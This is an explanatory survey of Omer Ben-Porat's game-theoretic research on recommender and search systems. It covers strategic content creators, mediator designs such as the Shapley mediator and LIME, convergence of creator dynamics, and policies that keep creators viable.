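# Omer Ben-Porat's research on incentives and mechanism design in recommender systems

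## Background: creators, rankings and mediators

A recommender system is software that picks which items (videos, articles, songs, products) a platform shows to each user. Engineers usually take the stock of items as given and train the system to predict which item suits whom, but the people who supply the items see what gets shown and adjust what they offer. *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2019) describes a web page that holds some common information and some that exists nowhere else. Its author cares mostly about ranking well for the common information. A ranking function that favours focused pages serves current queries well, but it gives the author good reason to delete the unique information, and users who later search for it find nothing.

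Omer Ben-Porat, a computer scientist and assistant professor at the Technion in Haifa, uses game theory to study this loop. Ben-Porat earned a doctorate there under Moshe Tennenholtz and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Tel Aviv University, according to a biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation. According to Ben-Porat's homepage, the current focus is incentive-aware recommender systems and strategic behaviour in the presence of large language models. Nearly all the evidence in this line of work comes from theorems and simulations about small, stylised markets, and experiments with people are rare.

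### The terms, on a small example

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, give one with two creators, each of whom writes a single document on one of three topics. (The papers variously say author, publisher, content provider or player; "creator" covers them all.) Half of the users ask about topic 1, 30% about topic 2 and 20% about topic 3. The first creator writes on the three topics with quality 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the second with quality 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The platform shows each user the better document on the topic asked about and tosses a coin between equals. A creator's payoff is the share of users who see the document. Each cell gives the first creator's payoff, then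 the second's:

| | Second writes on topic 1 | Second writes on topic 2 | Second writes on topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writes on topic 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| First writes on topic 2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| First writes on topic 3 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0 |

The mediator is the rule the platform uses to decide whose item each user sees, given what all creators offer. In this example, the mediator is the best-match rule, which always shows the item that best suits the user or query. Different papers call this rule TOP, PRP or NIME.

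Suppose both creators start on topic 2, with a payoff of 0.15 each. The second creator can raise their payoff to 0.5 by switching to topic 1. After that, neither can gain by changing only their own topic, so the pair of choices is a pure Nash equilibrium. This process, in which one creator at a time switches to content that gives them a higher payoff, is called better-response dynamics. Here it stops after one step, but in other games it can cycle forever.

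User welfare is the total or average benefit that users get from what they are shown. If the benefit is the quality of the document, welfare at the equilibrium is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.57. It would rise to 0.61 if the first creator wrote on topic 3. The price of anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, here 0.61/0.57, or about 1.07. The loss arises because a mediocre text for 30% of users brings the first creator more exposure than a good one for 20%. Under the paper's other payoff scheme, which multiplies exposure by quality as a stand-in for clicks, the first creator prefers topic 3 and the loss disappears.

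Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that lead self-interested players to it. The textbook example is an auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly. Mediator design is more constrained because the designer can only intervene in an existing game, for instance by choosing which document to show, and cannot rewrite it.

### Two blogs on a line

In 1929, the economist Harold Hotelling published the classic example of competition on a line, with physical shops in mind. *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a blogging platform. Each of two blogs picks a point between 0 and 1, which could represent its mix of news and longer articles. Users' tastes are spread evenly over the same line, and the platform sends each user to the blog nearer to their taste. The distance between the two measures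 how poorly the blog suits that user.

With the blogs at 1/4 and 3/4, users travel 1/8 on average, which is the least possible. Neither blog will stay there, because each can gain users by moving toward the other. If the left one moves to 0.74, it captures everyone up to 0.745, nearly three quarters of the audience instead of half. The rival can respond in the same way. The only pure Nash equilibrium has both blogs at the centre, with identical content, and users travel 1/4 on average.

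For any fixed pair of blogs, no mediator gives users a shorter average distance to the blog they are sent to than the best-match rule does. The rule's only weakness is the positions it leads the blogs to choose. Problems also arise with more than two blogs. With three there is no pure Nash equilibrium, and with four or more the average distance in the worst equilibrium can be twice the optimum. Blogs in the model have no talents or convictions and can move without penalty, so it overstates how readily a real writer would drift to the middle.

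### Ranking by relevance when authors respond

Search engines had a version of the best-match rule long before recommenders did. Under the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977, an engine orders documents by their estimated probability of being relevant to the query. This ordering is the best an engine can do for the user under certain assumptions, including that one document's relevance does not depend on the others. Tennenholtz and Kurland argue that the principle is essentially the foundation of recommendation methods too.

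The optimality proof takes the documents as fixed, but Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, let creators choose them. They assume that users read only the top result and that a creator earns exactly what the reader gains, so any loss they find does not come from a conflict of interest between creator and reader over a given document. They allow creators to randomise over topics, and most of their bounds concern two creators.

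In the simplest case, every document covers one topic and all creators write equally well. Suppose there are two creators, and two thirds of queries concern topic 1 and one third topic 2. If both creators write on topic 1, they split its audience and get 1/3 each. Switching to topic 2 would also bring 1/3, so neither gains by switching. A third of users then find nothing, and the price of anarchy is 1.5. However, no other ranking rule can do better than the principle on this example.

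It fails when creators differ in skill. Suppose the first creator could provide value 1 on topic A or 0.98 on topic B, while the second could provide 0.98 on A or almost nothing on B. Under the best-match rule, the first creator chooses A, so the second gets no readers there and nobody serves B well. Total value is about 1, although 1.96 was possible. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that the ratio of possible to actual value can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never exceeds it, provided no two qualities tie.

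If the engine instead tosses a coin whenever two documents on a topic are nearly equal in quality, the first creator can expect only 0.5 from a contested topic A and moves to B for 0.98. This leaves A to the second creator and recovers the full 1.96. For two creators, a rule of this kind keeps the price of anarchy to at most 1.683, whatever their skills. An engine could do better by assigning topics and ranking low any creator who disobeys. The paper excludes such rules as unfair, and shows that no rule that judges documents only by their quality on the topic can guarantee a price of anarchy below 1.5.

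Randomness can also help when a document may cover two topics. With the same split of queries, two thirds to one third, the ratio under the best-match rule is again 1.5. A rule that occasionally ranks a two-topic document above a focused one gives slightly worse answers to some queries in the short term, but it also gives creators a reason to cover the rarer topic. The ratio under this rule approaches 1 as the inconvenience of reading a mixed document shrinks.

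These worst-case guarantees show that ranking by relevance can fail when authors respond to it, but not how often it does. The failure can occur without spam, which Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, treat as evidence that authors' incentives have consequences well beyond spam.

The group ran an experiment on how people respond to a ranking. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) had 52 students in an information retrieval course compete for the top rank on 31 queries over eight rounds. Each student competed on three queries, and nearly all queries had five competitors. The students wrote plain texts of at most 150 terms and earned course credit for ranking high. The ranking function stayed hidden, but after each round the students saw the ranking and their rivals' documents.

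Raifer and colleagues found that losers came to imitate winners. They followed documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, and measured features such as the share of query words in the text and the variety of its vocabulary. Whether a document began above or below the winner on a feature, it tended to move towards the winner's value. A classifier that used only changes in the documents, chiefly in relation to the last winner, and no information about the ranking function, predicted whether a former loser would win the next round with 87.8% accuracy. Predicting that every former loser would lose again would have been 75.3% accurate.

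The paper also gives a reason why imitation is sensible. If authors believe the ranking function has a single peak, with documents scoring worse the further they are from some ideal, then the winner's text is the best clue to where the peak is. Raifer and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which losers move their documents closer to the last winner's, while winners leave theirs unchanged. In this equilibrium, each author minimises regret, the gap between what they earned and what they could have earned had they known the function.

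The experiment supports the theory's premise, that authors respond systematically to rankings, more than it supports any remedy. All the contests used one kind of ranking function, so they cannot show whether a randomised rule would have kept the texts more varied. The feature analysis covered only documents that eventually won, which leaves out authors who imitated but kept losing. Each text also competed for only one query at a time. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) reports later student competitions with several queries for the same information need. It also proves that authors who keep switching to their best available response may never settle, even where an equilibrium exists.

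### Where mediators come from

The idea of a mediator, an outsider who steers a game, is older than search engines. In Robert Aumann's 1974 work on correlated equilibrium, the mediator only sends signals, as a traffic light does to drivers at a crossing, and the players follow them because doing so is in their interest. In 1995, Yoav Shoham and Tennenholtz studied a stronger kind of mediator, which restricts what the players may do.

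In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) study an outsider who can influence agents only by promising them money, and whom the agents trust to pay. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same service, its value to each of them halves. The outsider wants them to choose different services, and promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast and the second agent 10 if both choose slow. The first agent now does better by choosing fast whatever the second does, and the second does better by choosing slow whatever the first does. They therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, in finite games, an outsider can bring about an outcome in this way without paying exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium.

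Unlike earlier mediators, which served the players themselves, a recommender intervenes for the sake of users, who, as Ben-Porat, Goren and their co-authors point out, are not players in the game. It also allocates exposure instead of money.

### Predictors that compete for users

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2017) also applied the same reasoning to prediction in *Best Response Regression*. Websites that estimate apartment prices compete for visitors, who go to whichever site was right about their apartment. They therefore score a newcomer by the share of cases it predicts more accurately than an established rival, regardless of the size of the errors.

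They tested the idea on a standard dataset of 506 observations of Boston housing, over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Against ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error, the newcomer was closer on about 64% of unseen cases. Against a method that minimises absolute error, it was closer on 57%, and on 53% when the rival had also trained on the test cases. The newcomer's average loss, the usual measure of accuracy, stayed within 0.7% of the rival's. Their geometric argument suggests why. If a line beats the rival's line on certain points, so does any line between the two, so the newcomer can stay very close to the rival and still win those points.

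The rival in that experiment does not respond to its competitor, but in *Regression Equilibrium* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2019) every predictor can respond to the others. Each user now has a tolerance for error, accepts any prediction within it, and picks at random if there are several. The predictor that is most accurate on average can then be far from the most popular. In one illustration, the least-squares line satisfies 20% of users, while a line that ignores the upward trend in the data satisfies 60%.

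On any finite sample, this game has a pure Nash equilibrium, and better-response dynamics always reach one. The proof uses a potential function, which changes by exactly the switching player's gain at every switch. Since each switch raises the function and the sample allows only finitely many outcomes, the process must end. With enough data and predictors from classes of limited complexity, the equilibrium reached on the sample is also close to an equilibrium for the whole population. In simulations with two straight-line predictors, the players settled on visibly different lines, but when tolerance was low, roughly half of the points got no accurate prediction from either.

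The guarantee depends on users dividing their business among all acceptable predictors. If each user goes only to the most accurate one, an equilibrium may not exist. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz give an example in which data are spread evenly over three squares, placed high, low and high, and two players each choose one straight line. Whatever lines they choose, one of them can switch to another line and win nearly two thirds of the points. The best-match rule makes content recommendation winner-takes-all in the same way. In 2018, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proposed replacing it with a mediator based on the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint gain fairly.

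## 2018 to 2020: designing the recommendation rule and testing its stability

### A rule that is fair to creators

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, study an app that can show each user one creator's item or nothing at all. Each creator picks one item from a finite list and earns 1 whenever the app displays it. Each user's satisfaction with an item lies between 0 and 1. The mediator should be stable, meaning that a pure Nash equilibrium exists whatever the creators, items and users. It should also be fair to creators in four respects:

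- Null player: the app never shows a user an item that gives that user no satisfaction.
- Symmetry: two items that satisfy a user equally have the same chance of appearing.
- User-independence: the chances for one user do not depend on who the other users are.
- Leader monotonicity: the item that satisfies a user most has a better chance than any item that satisfies the user less.

The best-match rule is fair in this sense, and so is a rule that displays items in proportion to satisfaction. Neither is stable, and Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no fair rule that always shows something can be. Their proof uses two creators who choose from the same three items:

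| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | none | high | low |
| Item B | low | none | high |
| Item C | high | low | none |

Suppose one creator offers A and the other offers B. User 1 likes only B, user 2 likes only A, and user 3 likes both but prefers B, so the creator of B can expect more than half of the three displays. By the same reasoning, C beats B and A beats C. A creator who is behind can always switch to the item that beats the rival's, and if both offer the same item, either can gain by switching. The creators would stop switching only if the app chose between the two items with equal probability for the user who likes both, which leader monotonicity rules out. The argument still holds if the app shows something with any other fixed probability, so a fair and stable rule has to show something more often when the items are better.

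The Shapley value offers a way to do this. It divides a joint gain among N players by imagining that they arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever their arrival adds. Player j's share is the average over all N! orders:

φⱼ = (1/N!) Σ [v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of players who arrive before j, and v is the value a group can produce. For the app, the value of a group of creators to a given user is the user's satisfaction with the best item in the group. Suppose creator A's item would give a user satisfaction of 0.8 and creator B's would give 0.9. If A arrives first, A adds 0.8 and B adds 0.1. If B arrives first, B adds 0.9 and A adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.5. The Shapley mediator uses these averages as display probabilities, and shows nothing with the remaining probability of 0.1.

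Averaging over all orders is slow when there are many players, but here a short procedure gives the same result. The app draws a number Y uniformly between 0 and 1, then picks with equal probability among the items that would give the user a satisfaction of at least Y. If there are none, it shows nothing. In the example, both items qualify when Y is below 0.8, and only the second qualifies when Y is between 0.8 and 0.9.

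Creators settle under this rule because the game has a potential function, like the game between predictors described earlier. Each user can be pictured as a bar of length 1, and each item covers the bar from 0 up to the user's satisfaction with it. Creators who cover the same stretch share its length equally, and each creator's shares add up to their expected number of displays. A stretch that k creators cover has a score of its length times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If another creator covers it too, the score rises by the length divided by k + 1, which is what the new creator earns there. When a creator switches items, their payoff and the total score therefore change by the same amount, which makes the total score a potential function.

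The paper's worked example has two creators and three users. The first creator can offer either of two items, here called niche and broad, and the second has only one:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First creator, niche item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First creator, broad item | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second creator's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The best-match rule would show the first creator's niche item to users 2 and 3, but the broad item only to user 3, so the creator offers the niche item. Total user welfare is then 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2, whereas the broad item would have made it 2.6. Under the Shapley mediator, the first creator expects 0.7 displays from the niche item and 1.6 from the broad one, and so chooses the broad one. User welfare rises to 2.145, which is still below 2.6 because the app sometimes shows the worse item or nothing. If the first creator had kept the niche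 item, user welfare under the Shapley mediator would have been only 1.575, so the whole improvement comes from the change in what the creator offers.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also prove that the Shapley mediator is the only rule that is fair, efficient and stable. They call a mediator efficient if the probability of showing a user something equals the user's satisfaction with the best item on offer. Many fair rules are efficient, including one that runs the best-match rule with that probability and otherwise shows nothing. The theorem depends heavily on this definition of efficiency, which is a choice about how often to show nothing. A rule that halved all the Shapley mediator's display probabilities would still be fair and stable.

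The Shapley mediator's guarantees are better for creators than for users. If welfare means the total number of displays, the price of anarchy with N creators is at most (2N − 1)/N, which is 1.5 for two creators and approaches 2 as N grows. For users, it has no upper limit under either the Shapley mediator or the best-match rule if an empty slot is worth nothing to them. Leaving a slot empty makes sense for an app whose items are advertisements that interrupt something users value at 1, though hardly for a search engine. In the advertising case, the users' price of anarchy is at most 4 under the Shapley mediator, and about 1.76 according to numerical calculations, but it remains unlimited under the best-match rule.

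*Shapley Facility Location Games*, which Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz published in 2017, is a precursor to this idea. In its model, users themselves choose at random among facilities and may choose none. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that the game always has a pure Nash equilibrium, whatever space the users and facilities occupy, and that a platform can turn any such pattern of user choice into a mediator.

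### Redirecting users on Hotelling's line

In *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games*, the platform must send every user to some blog, and it aims to help users rather than be fair to creators. With n creators on Hotelling's line and evenly spread users, the best positions for users are 1/(2n), 3/(2n), and so on up to (2n − 1)/(2n). For four creators these are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and users travel 1/16 on average, half as far as in equilibrium under the best-match rule.

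A platform could assign each creator a position and send no users to anyone who disobeys. This dictating rule, which the paper calls DICT, makes the best positions the only equilibrium. But it can do harm when creators end up elsewhere, for instance because some cannot produce their assigned content. Ben-Porat and colleagues measure this risk by the intervention cost, which is the most that users' average distance under a mediator can exceed their average distance under the best-match rule, over all possible sets of positions.

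If one of four creators takes its assigned position at 1/8 and the other three slightly miss theirs, DICT sends every user to the creator at 1/8, and the average distance is about 0.391. The best-match rule would have kept it near 0.063, so the intervention cost of DICT is at least 0.328.

The paper's alternative is the Limited Intervention Mediator, or LIME. It treats the stretches between neighbouring best positions as gaps, and mostly avoids sending users in a gap to creators inside it. If there are creators on both sides of the gap, users in the gap go to the nearest creator outside it. If there are creators on only one side, they usually go to the nearest of those, but with a small probability LIME picks at random from all the creators. Users outside the gaps always go to the nearest creator, and so do users in a gap that contains every creator.

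When four creators hold the best positions, each gets a quarter of the users. If the leftmost moves from 1/8 to 1/4, its share grows to 5/16 under the best-match rule. Under LIME, its share drops to little more than 1/8, because it has entered a gap and loses users to the neighbour at 3/8. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, with three or more creators, the only equilibria place one creator at each of the best positions. No creator is then inside a gap, so LIME does not intervene and sends every user to the nearest creator.

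With four creators, the intervention cost of LIME is between 0.25 and 0.281, compared with at least 0.328 for DICT. The difference grows with the number of creators, because LIME's cost shrinks roughly as 2/n while the lower bound for DICT rises towards 1/2. At n = 4 the advantage is modest, and a possible extra distance of 0.25 is still four times the distance users travel at the optimum.

LIME also fails for two creators, who may settle at the two best positions but may also both settle at 1/4 or both at 3/4. The paper shows that a similar problem affects every neutral mediator, meaning one under which two creators who swap positions also swap payoffs. If such a mediator has an equilibrium for two creators, it has one in which both choose the same spot. A tie-breaking rule that favours one creator by name would solve this but would be somewhat less fair. For unevenly spread users, Ben-Porat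 and his co-authors offer a variant of LIME that places its gaps according to how the users are distributed. It again has a single equilibrium, but the platform must know the distribution.

### When the best-match rule settles

Both mediators give some users a worse item, or none, if creators offer the wrong things. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* gives a reason to keep the best-match rule. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, when each document covers one topic, every better-response dynamics under this rule ends in a pure Nash equilibrium, whether creators want exposure or clicks.

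These games have no potential function of the kind used for the Shapley mediator, so the proof has to rule out cycles directly. If a cycle existed among creators who want exposure, the best quality available on each topic would have to stay the same throughout. On the most popular topic, for example, a sole leader already has the largest possible audience and would not leave. Only the number of creators tied for the lead on a topic could change. The proof then assigns each topic a value, which is its audience divided by one more than the smallest number of leaders it has during the cycle. For each topic where a creator joins the tie, there must be another topic with a higher value. Repeating the argument gives an endless chain of topics with ever higher values, which is impossible with finitely many topics.

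This convergence result is compatible with the 2018 impossibility theorem, even though the best-match rule is fair and always shows something. The theorem concerns stability in every possible game, and its counterexample relies on items that each please two of the three users. Documents that each serve a single topic cannot create the same cycle of players switching items in response to one another. Ben-Porat and colleagues mention a different contrast, which is that the mediator in the earlier model may show an empty list. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the best-match rule never leaves the list empty and still has no equilibrium in the counterexample. They leave open whether convergence holds when documents cover several topics, and the 2018 example gives reason to doubt it.

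Smoother rules are less stable in the one-topic model. Under such a rule, the platform shows each document on a topic with a probability proportional to a continuous, increasing score of its quality. If creators want exposure and the top score is more than twice the bottom one, there is a game with four creators and three topics in which creators can keep switching topics in response to one another forever. Ignoring quality altogether restores convergence but hardly helps users. The randomness that Ben Basat and colleagues recommended to improve welfare can therefore undermine stability.

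### Slow convergence and bad equilibria

Even if creators are guaranteed to settle eventually, they may take too long or settle on the wrong topics. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz examine both problems in *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems* (2020). They keep the best-match rule and add a conversion rate, the amount a creator earns per reader on each topic. Creators still settle eventually if, on every topic, a better writer earns at least as much per reader as a worse one. Without this assumption, three creators with three topics can return to their starting point after seven profitable switches.

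With P creators and T topics, the number of switches can be at least ((T − 2)/P + 1)^P, which is exponential in the number of topics when there are enough creators. The paper illustrates this with three creators and five equally popular topics. All three creators write equally well on topic 1. On every other topic, the second creator beats the first, and the third beats both. Everyone starts on topic 1. The first creator tries the other topics one by one, gaining a little each time, until the second takes over the first's current topic. The first then returns to topic 1 and starts again on the remaining topics. Each time the third creator displaces the second, the other two begin another round. The path printed in the paper has 48 switches (30 by the first creator, 14 by the second and 4 by the third) and stops before reaching an equilibrium.

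The path is this long because creators switch topics even for small gains. If each had gone straight to their most profitable topic, with the strongest creator moving first, three switches would have been enough.

In another example, user welfare depends heavily on which equilibrium creators reach. Topic 1 attracts 60% of readers and topic 2 attracts 40%. The first creator's quality is 1 on topic 1 and 1/3 on topic 2, while the second's is 2/3 and 1/3. A reader of topic 2 is worth 1 to either creator, but a reader of topic 1 is worth only 1/3 to the first and 1/5 to the second. In one equilibrium, the first creator writes on topic 1 and the second on topic 2, and user welfare is about 0.73. In another, both write on topic 2, so readers of topic 1 find nothing and welfare is about 0.13. The first creator is indifferent between the topics in this second equilibrium, which would disappear if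 a reader of topic 1 were worth slightly more to that creator. The problem doesn't depend on such ties, though. In their appendix, Ben-Porat and colleagues construct games in which the best equilibrium is better than the worst by an arbitrarily large factor.

Their remedy is for the platform to compute an equilibrium and suggest topics to creators. The algorithm repeatedly finds the topic that would currently give its best available writers the highest payoff, and reserves a place on it. Once some group of reserved places has exactly as many eligible writers as places, the algorithm assigns those writers to them and continues. Its running time grows as P^2.5 × T. The equilibrium it finds may not be a good one, and the paper leaves open how to compute the best. The algorithm also assumes that the platform knows how well every creator would write on every topic, including those they have never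 tried.

Ben-Porat and colleagues conclude that recommender systems "are not self-regulated markets". They imagine a feature that suggests topics to creators based on what they have already written, much as Amazon suggests products to customers. Their theorems show that creators left to themselves can take a very long time to reach an outcome, or reach a bad one, but not that following the algorithm's suggestions would leave readers better off.

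### The reviewers' doubts and later models

NeurIPS 2020 accepted the paper and published its four reviews. One reviewer objected that the paper's recommender is trivial, since it knows every quality score and always picks the best item, and saw no real connection to recommender systems. Two questioned the dynamics. One asked why creators should follow better responses instead of no-regret learning, and the other considered slow convergence "expected, and somewhat meaningless". Two reviewers were dissatisfied with the treatment of welfare, which motivates the paper but plays no part in its main theorems. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance as a poster for the strength of the theory, despite "a strong worry" about the dynamics and the restriction to pure equilibria.

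The objection to the dynamics is partly justified. The 2019 convergence paper had already identified a class of games that settle quickly when creators want exposure. These games have no ties and as many creators as topics, and if creators take turns and always choose their best topic, the number of switches grows at most with the square of the number of creators. The exponential result shows how long convergence can take when creators improve in small steps and in an unlucky order, but it does not predict how long real creators take.

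Later work from Tennenholtz's group, without Ben-Porat, addresses all three objections in a different model. In *The Search for Stability* (2023), Madmon, Pipano and colleagues let creators choose any point in a continuous space of content instead of one topic from a list. Each creator has an initial document and incurs a loss by departing from it. Users want content at a particular point, and the platform decides how to divide exposure based on how close each document is to that point.

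In this model, the best-match rule can leave even two creators without a pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose both start at the same point, as far as possible from what users want, and the penalty for moving all the way to the users' ideal point is more than half of the total exposure. If both stay where they started, either can win every user by moving slightly closer, and the other can then move closer still. If both reach the ideal point, each would do better by returning to the start, and the one who remains can then move part of the way back and still win. The convergence theorem of 2019 therefore depends on the assumption that creators choose from a fixed list of topics and cannot outdo a rival by a small adjustment.

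Madmon and colleagues also examine two smoother rules. The softmax rule gives closer documents exponentially more exposure. Creators can cycle under it, but in simulations they settled in almost every case, and for some settings users did better than under the best-match rule. The linear rule gives each of n creators 1/n of the exposure, plus or minus an amount proportional to how much closer or farther their document is than the average of their rivals'. This game has a potential function, so creators always settle, at least to within any chosen margin. If distance is squared, each creator has a best document whatever the others do, and it lies somewhere between the initial document and the users' ideal. The drawback is that exposure must respond less to relevance as the number of creators grows, because otherwise some shares would become negative.

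*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) takes up the suggestion of no-regret learning. A creator learns without regret if the shortfall in their average payoff, compared with what the best single document would have earned in hindsight, shrinks to zero over time. The paper considers rules that score each document by its distance from what users want and divide exposure in proportion to the scores. If the score is a concave function of distance, meaning that it falls at least as steeply at large distances as at small ones, the creators' choices, averaged over time, approach a Nash equilibrium. The softmax rule does not meet this condition. The theorem covers only the average, so the documents themselves could keep changing, although they also settled in the simulations.

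The simulations also measure welfare for users and creators. Rules that reward relevance more strongly draw creators closer to what users want, which benefits users but leaves creators with a larger penalty for departing from their initial documents. Madmon and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting, mostly with three creators, and found the same trade-off when they varied the number of creators and how heavily departures were penalised. The simulated creators all used the same learning algorithm, so the results apply more to competent optimisers than to the students in Raifer and colleagues' experiment, who imitated winners.

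## 2020 to 2023: creators who leave and creators who choose quality

In Ben-Porat's games of 2018 to 2020, creators change what they publish but never stop publishing, even if few people see it. Real creators need income and may quit. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models a platform whose creators can leave. Ben-Porat is a co-author and did part of the work as an intern at Google Research. Each creator has a viability threshold, the least exposure they need in a period to stay on the platform, and leaves permanently if they fall below it.

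### Keeping creators in business

The paper's smallest example has three creators and six users on a line. Each user asks for one item per period, and each creator needs two users per period to stay. Creator 1 is the best match for users 1, 2 and 3, creator 2 for users 4 and 5, and creator 3 for user 6 alone. Users 3 and 5 are almost halfway between two creators, so their best match is worth 1 + ε to them and the next best 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The table gives each user's benefit per period:

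| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-match rule, first period | 2 | 2 | 1 + ε | 2 | 1 + ε | 2 | 10 + 2ε |
| Best-match rule, later periods | 2 | 2 | 1 + ε | 2 | 1 + ε | 0 | 8 + 2ε |
| With subsidies | 2 | 2 | 1 − ε | 2 | 1 − ε | 2 | 10 − 2ε |

Under the best-match rule, creator 3 has only one user and leaves after the first period. User 6 is then left with creator 2, whose content is worth nothing to them. The platform can prevent this with a subsidy, which means showing a user a less suitable item so that its creator stays. The platform sends user 5 to creator 3, which leaves creator 2 one user short, so it also sends user 3 to creator 2. Users 3 and 5 each lose 2ε per period, while user 6 keeps a benefit of 2.

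The platform's objective in this model counts only user welfare, so it subsidises a creator only if users gain overall. An individual user can still lose a lot. In another example, a creator needs ten users but is the best match for only nine. Recruiting a tenth lowers that user's welfare by 8ε per period and raises total welfare by only ε.

Mladenov and colleagues treat finding the best policy as a constrained matching problem. The platform decides what share of each kind of query to send to each creator, so as to maximise total user benefit in one period. The constraint is that any creator who receives queries must receive enough to reach their threshold. If the mix of queries is the same in every period, repeating this solution gives the best long-run average. Choosing which creators to keep is hard, and no known method does it quickly in every large case. Once those creators are chosen,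 standard linear programming finds the query shares. In practice, they solve an easier version in which the platform can keep a fraction of a creator, and then round the answer.

They tested this policy in simulations, first on artificial data with creators and users scattered over a two-dimensional map of topics. They measured welfare by distance, with zero as the best possible score. When some topics were popular and others had small but loyal audiences, the best-match rule scored −5.68 and ended with an average of 34.4 creators, while the matching policy scored −3.40 and kept 42.0. When topics were equally popular, the gap was smaller. The best-match rule scored −2.41 and kept 43.8 creators, and the matching policy scored −1.23 and kept 48.0.

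Other simulations used tastes estimated from MovieLens film ratings, with each film standing for a creator, and from Twitter follower lists. The matching policy again kept more creators and gave users a higher average benefit. However, the datasets supplied only the tastes, and creators' departures were simulated with a threshold rule. The results therefore show what subsidies can achieve if creators follow that rule, but not whether real creators do.

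### Learning tastes while creators may leave

The matching policy requires the platform to know what every user likes. In *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023) drop this assumption and build on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Each pull earns something and reveals something about the machine, so the gambler must balance trying new machines against playing the best one found so far.

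Here the arms are creators, and pulling one means showing that creator's item to the user who has just arrived. The platform can see the user's type, such as an age group, but has to learn how much each type likes each creator. Its regret is how far its total benefit over T users falls short of what the best policy would achieve if all tastes and the frequency of each type were known. The average loss per user shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but if regret grows in proportion to T, the platform keeps losing a fixed share of the possible benefit.

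Even a platform that knows all users' tastes has to decide which creators to keep by giving them extra showings. In one example, two types of user arrive equally often. Type 1 users get a benefit of 1 from creator 1 and nothing from creator 2, and the reverse is true for type 2. In every period of 100 users, creator 1 needs 10 showings to stay and creator 2 needs 60. If the platform always shows users their best match, creator 2 gets about 50 showings and soon leaves, after which half of all users get nothing. Total benefit over T users is then about 0.5T. If the platform instead shows creator 2 to about 20% of type 1 users, both creators stay. About 10 showings in every 100 are wasted, but total benefit rises to about 0.9T.

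Now suppose only 10% of users are of type 2. Keeping creator 2 still takes 60 showings per period, but only about 10 of them go to users who like the content. The other 50 are wasted, so the total benefit is about 0.5T. Letting creator 2 leave disappoints only the type 2 users and gives about 0.9T.

Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that two simple policies, never subsidising anyone and always keeping everyone, can each have regret proportional to T. Never subsidising can fail even if creators normally have enough users. If both creators need 40 showings and the two types arrive equally often, the chance that one falls short in a given period is about 3.5%, but over 200 periods a shortfall is almost certain, and the creator who falls short leaves permanently.

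Their algorithm first explores for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the number of users, while keeping every creator viable. It then estimates users' tastes, chooses which creators to keep, and subsidises only those. If periods are not too long, its regret is also of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million users, T^(2/3) is 10,000.

No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than T^(2/3). To see why, suppose two creators serve the same group of users, which can support only one of them. If one creator is better by about T^(−1/3) per user, identifying the better one takes about T^(2/3) rounds. The platform can keep both for that long and lose some reward in each round, or it can let one leave earlier and risk losing about T^(−1/3) on every later user in the group. Either way, the loss is of order T^(2/3).

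The guarantee also requires the platform to know all creators' thresholds and to be able to keep every creator viable while it explores. Without the thresholds, any algorithm's regret is proportional to T. A platform that tests how little exposure a creator will accept may lose that creator permanently. Ben-Porat and Torkan suggest that creators could report their own thresholds, but creators would then have a reason to exaggerate.

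The paper describes staying or leaving as strategic behaviour, but the creators in its model follow a fixed rule. Ben-Porat and Torkan rule out the kind of manipulation found in research on bandits with strategic arms, where the arms manipulate what the platform learns. In a 2019 model by Mark Braverman and colleagues, for example, an arm can keep part of the reward it generates.

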